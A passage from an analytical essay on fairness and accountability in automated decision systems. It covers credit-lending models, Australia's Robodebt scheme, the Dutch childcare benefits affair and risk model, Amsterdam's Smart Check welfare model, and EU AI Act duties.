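| 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
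| 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 |

When a borrower's chance of repaying is between two thirds and 80 percent, a loan on average helps the borrower but loses the lender money. Jamila's score put her chance at 70 percent. Of ten people who really have that chance, seven repay and gain 75 credit score points each, while three default and lose 150 each.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 200 have a 75 percent chance and 700 have a 50 percent chance. In a larger group, 60 percent of applicants have a 90 percent chance and the rest a 50 percent chance. A lender interested only in profit approves 10 percent of the disadvantaged group and 60 percent of the larger one.

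Suppose a regulator requires equal approval rates, and the lender picks the common rate that earns it the most. If the larger group has 2,000 applicants, the lender chooses 30 percent, because each further percentage point would lose it 15 units on ten bad loans in the disadvantaged group and earn only 10 units on twenty good loans in the larger group. If the larger group has 9,000 applicants, each further point earns 45 units in that group, more than the 15 lost in the other, so the lender goes up to 60 percent.

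| Approval rate in the disadvantaged group | Average score change per applicant in that group |
|---|---|
| 10% (profit only) | +5.25 |
| 30% (equal rates, 2,000 in the other group) | +9 |
| 40% | +5.25 |
| 54% | 0 |
| 60% (equal rates, 9,000 in the other group) | −2.25 |

The same rule therefore gives the disadvantaged group its best possible result in one market and lowers its average score in the other, where it harms the 300 people who get loans with only a 50 percent chance of repaying. In the smaller market, the rule harms the other group, because the lender now refuses 600 of its members who each have a 90 percent chance of repaying.

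Liu and colleagues prove more generally that equal approval rates harm the disadvantaged group if it is a small enough share of applicants and lending to it at the other group's usual rate would lower its average score. Requiring equal approval rates only among people who would repay can also do harm. With 9,000 people in the other group, this second rule would raise approvals in the disadvantaged group to 68 percent, which is more harmful than the first rule. The second rule is safer when both groups' scores have the same spread and differ only in their average, but neither rule is better in every case.

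They also prove that a lender interested only in profit never lowers a group's average score, provided its standard for approving loans is stricter than the borrower's own interests require. That condition is reasonable for an ordinary bank, which loses the money it lent when a borrower defaults and earns only interest when one repays. It may not hold for very expensive loans. If fees are so high that a repaid loan earns as much as a default costs, the lender expects to profit from anyone who is more likely than not to repay, including many people whom the loan will hurt. A high approval rate for a disadvantaged group would then be a bad sign.

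Equal approval rates look better if the lender underestimates the group's chance of repaying. Suppose the 700 applicants it rates at 50 percent actually have a 70 percent chance. Approving 60 percent of the group then raises the group's average credit score by 11.25 points instead of lowering it by 2.25. A lender that has always refused such applicants has no repayment records that would reveal its mistake.

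Liu and colleagues suggest instead choosing the approval rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would approve 30 percent and give up the equivalent of the profit on 50 repaid loans. This can mean a separate cut-off for the group, which they acknowledge may face legal challenges. American law long allowed something similar through special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would probably not otherwise qualify. Under the 2026 rule, for-profit lenders can no longer limit these programs by race, color, national origin or sex. A lender could instead lower its cut-off to two thirds for everyone, which has the same effect in this example but would usually cost more.

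### Testing the model on real lending

Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, and the results matched their theory. However, they assumed the effects of repaying and defaulting rather than measuring them. They also assumed that being refused a loan has no effect, although a refused borrower may turn to a more expensive lender. A credit score is also only a rough measure of how someone's life is going.

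Later researchers have tried to learn the effects from data. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes methods that learn a decision rule from past records, then estimate its delayed effects from what happened to people afterwards, giving more weight to past cases in which the decision resembles the one the new rule would make. The method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) also guarantees that the chance of returning a model that fails the long-term fairness test stays below a tolerance the user chooses, such as 5 percent. With enough data and under mild assumptions, it will also find a model that passes, if one exists.

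This improves on assuming the numbers, but the lender must have followed its borrowers for years. Reweighting past cases also cannot show the effect of loans that nobody made, so a lender that never approves anyone below 80 percent learns nothing about the people between the two thresholds unless it approves some of them as an experiment. The pool of applicants can also change, for instance in a recession, so a model that once helped may need testing again.

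### Which duty would reveal which fault

A lender could meet any one of these duties and still treat people badly in ways that another would reveal.

| Fault | Reasons for refusal | Comparing groups' approval rates | Following borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model penalizes the name Jamila | Reveals it, if the reasons are accurate | Rarely reveals it, because few people have the name | Misses it, because she never gets a loan |
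| The model uses college default rates | Reveals the factor but not the pattern | Reveals the pattern | Misses refused applicants |
| The lender approves people who will probably default | Misses it, because approved applicants get no letter | Can make the lender look fairer | Reveals it |
| The lender advertises only in some neighborhoods | Misses it | Misses people who never apply | Misses it |

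To find the last fault, someone has to compare the lender's applicants with the area's residents. A regulator can do this more easily than a person who never saw the advertisement.

Different people also have to enforce the duties. Jamila can challenge a reason once she has the letter. Comparing groups takes a regulator, or a plaintiff who can obtain the lender's records. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to check that each borrower can probably repay, which prevents some harmful loans. But a lender can meet that requirement on every loan without finding out whether its lending left a group better off.

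## Robodebt and appeals that corrected cases but not the rule

An American lender must give reasons for refusing credit, but it does not have to offer an independent appeal. Australian welfare recipients can appeal to an independent tribunal, which can substitute its own decision. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to demand repayment of benefits from hundreds of thousands of people. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected the system's method in individual cases, but the government kept using it on other recipients.

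### How averaging produced debts

Robodebt applied a fixed rule and used no machine learning. Many Australian benefits depend on fortnightly earnings, which recipients report to Centrelink, the government's benefits agency. The tax office has earnings totals from employers, often for much longer periods. Robodebt divided each total evenly across the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the recipient had reported.

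Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. Averaging her A$26,000 in pay over the year's 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each one, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 (a simplified rule), the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,200 in total, even though she owes nothing. The government also charged a 10 percent "recovery fee", which brings the demand to A$5,720.

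The tax data and the arithmetic in this example are correct, but the rule wrongly treats a yearly total as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a Federal Court judge wrote that this flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials, since many recipients have casual or intermittent work. Comparing error rates between women and men, or between ethnic groups, might not have exposed it, because the rule could be wrong equally often for each group.

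### Who had to prove the debt

Before Robodebt, staff picked out the cases most likely to involve an overpayment and reviewed them by hand, often asking the recipient and the employer for more information. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, writes that under Robodebt, staff stopped using their powers to get records from employers, and recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves. If recipients did not reply, or the department found their answer unsatisfactory, the department assumed they owed the money. It could then reduce their benefits, take their tax refunds or send debt collectors.

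Deanna Amato, a local government employee, learned of her debt in January 2019, when the government took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. Centrelink said she owed A$2,754 for student support paid in 2012 and had sent its letters to an old address, according to Carney (2019). Although Centrelink had been able to check her case all along, it did so only after she sued. It then recalculated the debt as A$1.48, as The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019) reports.

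### What the tribunal decided and the department did

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, ruled in March 2017 that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to address particular legal questions. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not consider whether averaging was lawful.

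The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the ruling. The department accepted the result in that case, did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, and kept averaging. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal made 431 decisions questioning averaging as a basis for debts, and about 114 accepting it in the circumstances of the case. The department did not seek a second review of any adverse decision. It reasoned that it could keep using the method because not every tribunal member rejected it.

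First-level decisions were private, so a recipient preparing an appeal could not look up the cases others had won. A second review would usually have produced a published decision. An internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to seek a second review, because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The official who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

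The fault was therefore in a rule, and the department had the evidence and the power to change it. A tribunal member could cancel a debt but could not order the department to stop averaging other people's income.

### The court case, the inquiry and the compensation

Amato took her case to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. Clearing her debt could have ended the dispute without a ruling on averaging, but her lawyers continued the case. In November 2019, the government conceded that the method was unlawful (Victoria Legal Aid, *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*, 2020). In May 2020, it announced refunds of A$721 million.

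A class action that began in November 2019 sought repayment of the money and damages. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) contains the official figures, except for the number of people registered for the second settlement, which comes from The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

| | People | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully asserted | About 433,000 | At least A$1.763 billion |
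| Money recovered from them | About 381,000 | About A$751 million |
| First settlement, 2021 | Those who had repaid money, with some exceptions | About A$112 million |
| Second settlement, 2026 | About 125,000 registered | Up to A$475 million in compensation |

When Murphy approved the first settlement, there was little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. That changed in July 2023, when a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, published its report. The commission found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and that the proposal put to Cabinet left the warning out. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Albanese quoted. The commission also found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and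 later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

The inquiry's documents supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. The government settled before the claim went to trial, and Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. Sanctions against individuals have been limited. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found that two of six people referred to the commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence.

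### Weighing the cost of error against the cost of procedure

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure the government owes someone before it takes away a benefit. An agency had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments without first holding a hearing. The Court weighed how much a person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much the safeguard would burden the government. It ruled against Eldridge, partly because such decisions rested mostly on medical reports and he could have a hearing afterwards.

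This test does not bind Australian courts, but it helps show what was wrong with Robodebt. The debts averaged about A$4,000. If asking an employer for pay records costs A$200, the check is worthwhile when it prevents a false debt of average size in more than one case in twenty. Counting the distress and hardship that false debts cause would justify the check at an even lower rate of error.

When the test is applied to one debt at a time, it can still undervalue a challenge to the rule itself. Suppose a court ruling on averaging would have cost A$1 million. Nobody would spend that to settle one debt of A$4,000, but the cost would be about A$2.30 each if divided among 433,000 people. The legal scholar Danielle Citron similarly argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that challenging software may be too expensive for a single case, but courts should count the benefit to the many people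 for whom a successful challenge can correct the same error.

### Managing accuracy

Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, doubted that hearings could make a mass benefits program accurate. In "The Management Side of Due Process" (1974) and the book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), he argued that accuracy depends more on how an agency manages its ordinary decisions. Appeals reach only the people who complain, and staff who decide other cases may learn nothing from one correction. On this view, an agency should check samples of its decisions, look for patterns of error and change its instructions or training.

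Suppose the department had picked 500 debts at random and obtained pay records for each. If 200 were false, it could have estimated that 40 percent of all its debts were false, give or take about 4 percentage points, without any recipient having to appeal. But the auditors would have needed to compare each debt with actual fortnightly pay. If they had checked only whether the software averaged correctly, they would have found almost nothing wrong.

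Mashaw's approach also depends on managers who want to find mistakes. The department had already failed to act on legal advice and a growing number of tribunal decisions, so it might have ignored the results of a sample too. Someone outside the agency has to be able to see the results and force a response.

Citron's proposals address part of this problem. She argues that programmers can make new policy by accident when they turn legal rules into code, without the public notice that new rules normally require. She wants agencies to test their software, open its rules to scrutiny and keep audit trails of how it reached each decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that the government explain automated decisions in plain language, make the underlying rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and consider giving a public body the power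 to audit them. Openness would have helped recipients, but it might not have stopped Robodebt. Carney wrote in 2019 that legal experts had set out their objections three years earlier.

### Who appeals and what it costs

The success rate of appeals can be very different from an agency's error rate, though people often cite it as evidence of how accurate the agency's decisions are. Suppose 400 of 1,000 debts are false and 50 people appeal, 40 of them with false debts. If the tribunal decides every case correctly, 80 percent of appeals succeed, twice the true error rate. The other 360 people with false debts get no help. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court noted that reversal rates ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent depending on which decisions one counted.

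The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* gives recent Australian figures on first-level appeals over social security payments. The figures combine decisions made by staff and by software, so they cannot show how automated decisions compare with others.

| Year | Appeals received | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 8,831 | 2,028 (23%) |
| 2021–22 | 6,694 | 1,770 (26%) |
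| 2022–23 | 7,433 | 1,954 (26%) |
| 2023–24 | 4,741 | 2,333 (49%) |

The agency handled about 3.7 million claims in 2023–24, or roughly 780 for every appeal. People also appeal against debts and cancelled payments, so this is not a true appeal rate, but it suggests that the tribunal reviews few of the agency's decisions. The jump to 49 percent may partly reflect another faulty rule. That year the tribunal decided a number of cases about "income apportionment", an older and also unlawful way of spreading earnings across benefit periods. Recipients must go through an internal review before they can reach the tribunal, and the agency publishes no figures on how many people request one or succeed.

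An appeal is free but slow. The agency aims to finish 70 percent of internal reviews within seven weeks, and the typical tribunal case in 2023–24 took another 15 weeks. Recipients told inquiries that the process was intimidating and that staff had refused them a formal review or steered them to a less formal one. A recipient who needs payslips from years ago and usually has no lawyer could reasonably decide to pay a debt she does not owe.

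The second settlement also indicates how many people a procedure can miss. People who had repaid unlawful debts can get A$1,750 without proving further loss, but they had to register, which the first settlement did not require. There were 125,000 registrations, equal to less than 30 percent of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts.

### Making a successful appeal count for others

Australia replaced its tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and can compel a department to attend. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers, and can send an important case to a senior panel whose rulings other members must generally consider. Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal, thinks these powers would have brought Robodebt to a head by March 2017, but acknowledges that a department could avoid a panel ruling by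 offering to settle.

A department can also disagree with a ruling openly. In August 2024, the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment. In October, the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). Agencies need some freedom to disagree, since tribunal members can be wrong and contradict one another. Murphy argued that the government should have either followed the Robodebt decisions or appealed to a court that could settle the question. If agencies had a duty to do one or the other, one person's win would protect everyone under the same rule.

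It would not help if the reviewers accepted a bad rule, as Dutch courts did for years in the childcare benefits affair.

### What individual hearings still offer

Mashaw's sampling could have exposed income averaging, but Carney ruled against the practice in individual cases, and Amato's own case forced the government to concede. Recipients had a reason to pursue the question of whether averaging was lawful, which the department's managers preferred to avoid. The tribunal also spared people who won their appeals from paying unlawful debts, in some cases years before the refunds.

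Hearings can also bring out facts that no dataset contains. The second settlement allows for this by letting claimants choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Beach approved the fixed payments because assessing every small claim would cost too much and burden the claimants. People who suffered greater losses, such as psychiatric illness, can submit evidence and receive more. Administering the scheme may still cost up to A$60 million, or about A$480 per registered claimant.

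A person whom the state accuses of owing money also has a non-comparative claim, in Feinberg's sense, to a chance to answer before the state takes the money, even if the state's rule is nearly always right. An appeal after the government has seized a tax refund meets that claim poorly. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency generally not start or continue collecting a debt while the recipient is disputing it. That would protect people who appeal, but those who never open the letter would still depend on the agency to have a lawful rule and to check the facts first.

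## Dutch welfare checks from the childcare benefits affair to Smart Check

Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefits could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the practice that ruined many of them. The tax office had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly with the help of a model that counted not being Dutch as a risk. The city of Amsterdam later tried to build a welfare model, Smart Check, without that kind of bias. It consulted experts and tested the model for years, but abandoned it after a few months of real use.

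### How a small mistake became a large debt

The Netherlands pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Low-income families can get up to 96 percent of the cost, and high-income families get a third. The tax office pays in advance, works out the final amount later, and asks parents to return any excess.

It often demanded everything back, a policy that became known as the all-or-nothing practice. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a missing signature on the childcare contract was enough to trigger this, as was a late or incomplete payment of the parents' share. Suppose childcare costs €12,500 a year. A low-income family receives €12,000 and should add €500, but pays only €400. Under a proportional rule, the allowance would cover 96 percent of the €12,400 actually paid, and the family would return €96. Under the all-or-nothing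 practice, it would owe the full €12,000. A high-income family that made the same mistake would owe about €4,160, because it had received less.

The tax office could also label such parents fraudsters. If they then owed more than €3,000, it automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from paying in installments. Amnesty International describes families who lost their homes, jobs and marriages.

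*Ongekend onrecht* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), a report by a committee of the lower house of parliament, blames all three branches of government. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and also includes the highest administrative court, had recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that an office paying so many benefits had to work like a machine, and parliament accepted this. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, added that legislators had left a crucial article of the law unclear.

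The courts then read the law strictly. At a Tweede Kamer (2023) hearing, the judge Van Ettekoven said that Dutch judges in principle may not test an act of parliament against general principles such as proportionality. That excuses the courts only if the act itself required full repayment, and the 2020 committee concluded that it did not. Unlike the tribunal members in the Robodebt cases, Dutch judges accepted the bad rule of full repayment for years, so parents who appealed fared no better than parents who paid. The court abandoned the rule in a ruling of October 23, 2019.

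The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, a month after the committee published its findings. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, gives a later count of nearly 35,000 people wrongly accused over six years.

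### The tax office's risk model

The tax office began using a risk model in 2013. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that the office trained the model on correct and incorrect applications. The model scored each new application from 0 to 1 according to how closely it resembled the incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare center. Each month, staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores. They could hold up payment and ask for documents, but they could not see why an application had scored high.

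One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office's director said that nationality alone could never produce a high score, since several indicators had to coincide. But it could still determine who got checked. If a Dutch and a non-Dutch parent would otherwise both score 0.76, and being non-Dutch adds 0.05, only the non-Dutch parent's score passes 0.8.

The office had a reason to look at foreign applicants' status, because their right to benefits depends on living in the country legally. However, the model had no indicator for legal residence and used nationality alone. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this discriminatory and unlawful, and reached the same conclusion about the office's use of nationality in looking for organized fraud. It later fined the office €2.75 million, according to Nextens. The office had already removed the nationality indicator from the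 model in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict mistakes.

### What an unbiased model would have prevented

The best evidence on this comes from *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens). It compared people of foreign and Dutch origin among everyone who received childcare benefits in 2014 and in 2018. Each figure is the rate at which people of foreign origin faced a measure, divided by the rate for people of Dutch origin.

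| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection by a "high allowance, high risk" rule | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigation by the team that pursued childcare agencies | 16.10 | team disbanded |
| Ordinary checks before the final award | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The "high allowance" rule selected people who received large sums, but in 2014 it selected people of foreign origin more than five times as often, perhaps because more of them had low incomes and so received more. An unbiased model would not have changed that gap or the larger one among families investigated because of the agency they used.

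The model also selected too few people to account for most of the harm. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent about 7,200 to staff between 2013 and 2018. Even if each came from a different innocent parent who later came forward, those parents would be about a sixth of the 42,000. The model may have selected more, because the office also said that in principle it checked every application scoring above 0.8.

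The institute's ratios support the same conclusion. In 2014, people of foreign origin were twice as likely to face a check of any kind. An overall ratio of 2 is possible only if the ordinary checks, which had a ratio of 1.6, were by far the most common. If nobody went through more than one kind of check, the model, the "high allowance" rule and the agency investigations made up at most about 28 percent of the checks on people of foreign origin, though these may have been the most damaging ones.

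A fair selection would not have made the consequences milder either. Suppose 60 of the 100 selected families had each received €12,000 and underpaid their own share by €100. Together they would owe €720,000, whether or not nationality had influenced their selection. Under a proportional rule, they would owe €5,760.

An unbiased model would therefore have ended the serious wrong of treating people as suspects because of their nationality, but most of the financial ruin would have continued. Even Amnesty International's report on the model calls it a small but important part of the affair. The tax office could have removed the nationality indicator at any time. Parliament could have added a hardship clause, or the court could have adopted the 2019 reading years earlier, and either step would have helped Dutch and foreign parents alike.

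The institute's figures on the whole system also helped individual parents. No parent could prove discrimination from their own file, because the letters did not explain why the tax office had chosen to check that parent, and judges reviewed the written reasons for a decision without asking how the office had picked the case. The institute decided that the group figures were enough to presume discrimination in each complaint, so the tax office had to prove otherwise.

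### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. A caseworker there checks each welfare application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and be right about them more often. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

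The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how much each characteristic adds to a score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 was referred to the investigators.

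The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Its own staff had decided which of these cases deserved investigation, and the city admitted that this was partly subjective. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice.

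To make the model fair, the city chose to equalize the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this measure and three others for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
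| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

As with COMPAS, no realistic model can equalize all of these when the groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation. The city's choice is easy to defend as a way to share a burden between communities, but it offers less to individual applicants. The figures imply that 53 percent of Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate, compared with only 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure on its own measure to 13.7 percent, to match the Dutch one, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, against 26 percent for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

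### A bias that disappeared and came back reversed

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the people it flagged, who faced no consequences. Although the data excluded nationality, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women.

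The developers tried to correct this by *reweighting*, or making some past cases count more in training and others less. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, and swap these weights for the people who did not deserve investigation. In the reweighted data, half of each group would deserve investigation, and the model would be less likely to treat signs of foreign nationality as signs of error.

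This makes sense if past investigators judged non-Western applicants too harshly. It is hard to know whether they did, because the only record of who deserved investigation came from those same investigators. In tests, the method nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

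Reweighting widened other gaps. The model had already been wrongly flagging full-time parents more often than other people, and that difference grew. So did the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was correct. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighborhoods.

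In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, when it should have flagged fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding those who deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a cut-off that was too low for real applicants. The city could have raised it. A model can have this problem even if it looks good in training. Suppose a model flags 70 percent of the people who deserve investigation and 30 percent of those who do not. If half of all applicants deserve investigation, as in the training data, 70 percent of the flags are correct. If only 7 percent do, the model flags about a third of all applicants, and 85 percent of those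 flags are wrong.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men, a 22 percent gap would mean it wrongly flagged 146 of the women. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twelve. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but that would have meant investigating more real applicants. He conceded that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated.

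In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot would stop. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### The caseworkers who took over again

Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias before it brought in a model, which few agencies do. It found that the caseworkers had been wrongly flagging women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other nationals.

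| Who did the screening | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, 2022 test | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women |

So the biases that led the city to stop the model ran in the same direction as those of the caseworkers who took the work back. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls stopping "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why officials hold AI to a higher standard than people, and notes that nobody tried to correct the caseworkers systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has repeatedly postponed it.

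These are good objections to the way the city ended the project. If a city must screen applicants fairly, that duty applies whoever does the screening, and withdrawing a biased model does not fulfil it. But the objections do not establish that Amsterdam should have kept the model, which performed no better than caseworkers and flagged more people. It is also unclear whether the model or the caseworkers were more biased. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare them on the same applications. The city could have found out by randomly assigning half the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, then having the same investigators examine everyone who was flagged.

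Models and caseworkers also differ in ways that error rates do not show. A model's single rule is easier to test and correct than the habits of many caseworkers, but a mistake in it affects every similar applicant. Outsiders could examine Smart Check only because the city cooperated. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' data, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. A similar arrangement could let outsiders examine caseworkers' decisions too.

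### The welfare recipients who wanted no model at all

The city's data protection officer, a privacy commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others who represent them, did not. Its members first heard about the plan in the fall of 2021. They persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics and to leave out age, but in March 2022 they asked it to stop altogether. They wrote that the scheme was "disproportionate" because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

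This argument would hold even for a perfectly fair and much better model. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags only 10 percent of the rest, with the same rates in every group. Out of 1,000 applications, it finds 24 of the 30 frauds and flags 97 honest people. Four out of five people it sends to the investigators have done nothing wrong, and equal error rates for women and men or across nationalities do not reduce that number.

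The 3 percent figure may be a poor measure of what the model was for, because Smart Check looked for applications with significant errors as well as deliberate fraud. The city argued that catching errors early would save people from having to repay money later. That is a real benefit, given the harm repayment demands did to parents in the childcare benefits affair. But someone who has filled in a form incorrectly may need a phone call more than an investigator with the power to enter their home, so the city's argument also raises doubts about whether a flag should lead to an investigation.

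De Koning thought the council would never have approved the project because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefit system. Officials also pointed out that the existing process was biased. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agreed and said the council had always maintained this. The officials' point is a good answer to someone who prefers caseworkers to a model, but the council's members wanted recipients treated with less suspicion under either. They would have preferred the city to deal with rising living costs and the paperwork recipients must file whenever their circumstances change. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

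The city could not have met all of these demands alone. A spokesperson said that national welfare law obliges municipalities to punish people and creates distrust. Elected council members might at least have debated how much checking was justified, but they learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after the city had worked on it for years and in the month the pilot was due to start.

Surveys elsewhere suggest that officials should not guess what recipients want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes a study of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow decision by a person and a faster one by AI with more wrongful refusals. People on benefits were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. People not on benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when paid for accurate guesses. Telling participants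 they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly. These were hypothetical choices about who decides a claim, whereas Smart Check only chose whom to investigate, but they support the case for asking recipients before building anything.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge whether people are entitled to benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. A system that profiles individuals stays high-risk even if it only prepares a decision for someone else, so a model like Smart Check would very probably qualify. The act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

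| Duty | Who has it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Check the training data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them | Provider | The model |
| Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Provider | The model and its use |
| Put competent, trained staff in charge of oversight, and monitor the system | Deployer | The decision process |
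| Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | Deployer, if it is a public body | The wider system and the people it affects |
| Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person concerned | Deployer | A single decision |

No duty on this list requires each output to be fair. The closest is the right to an explanation, which applies when a decision based on the system has legal or similarly serious effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system flags an applicant and the city then refuses the benefit, the applicant could probably invoke this right. It is less clear whether an applicant could invoke it if the city investigates them for weeks and then grants the benefit, although Amsterdam's fairness measure was meant to protect people in that position.

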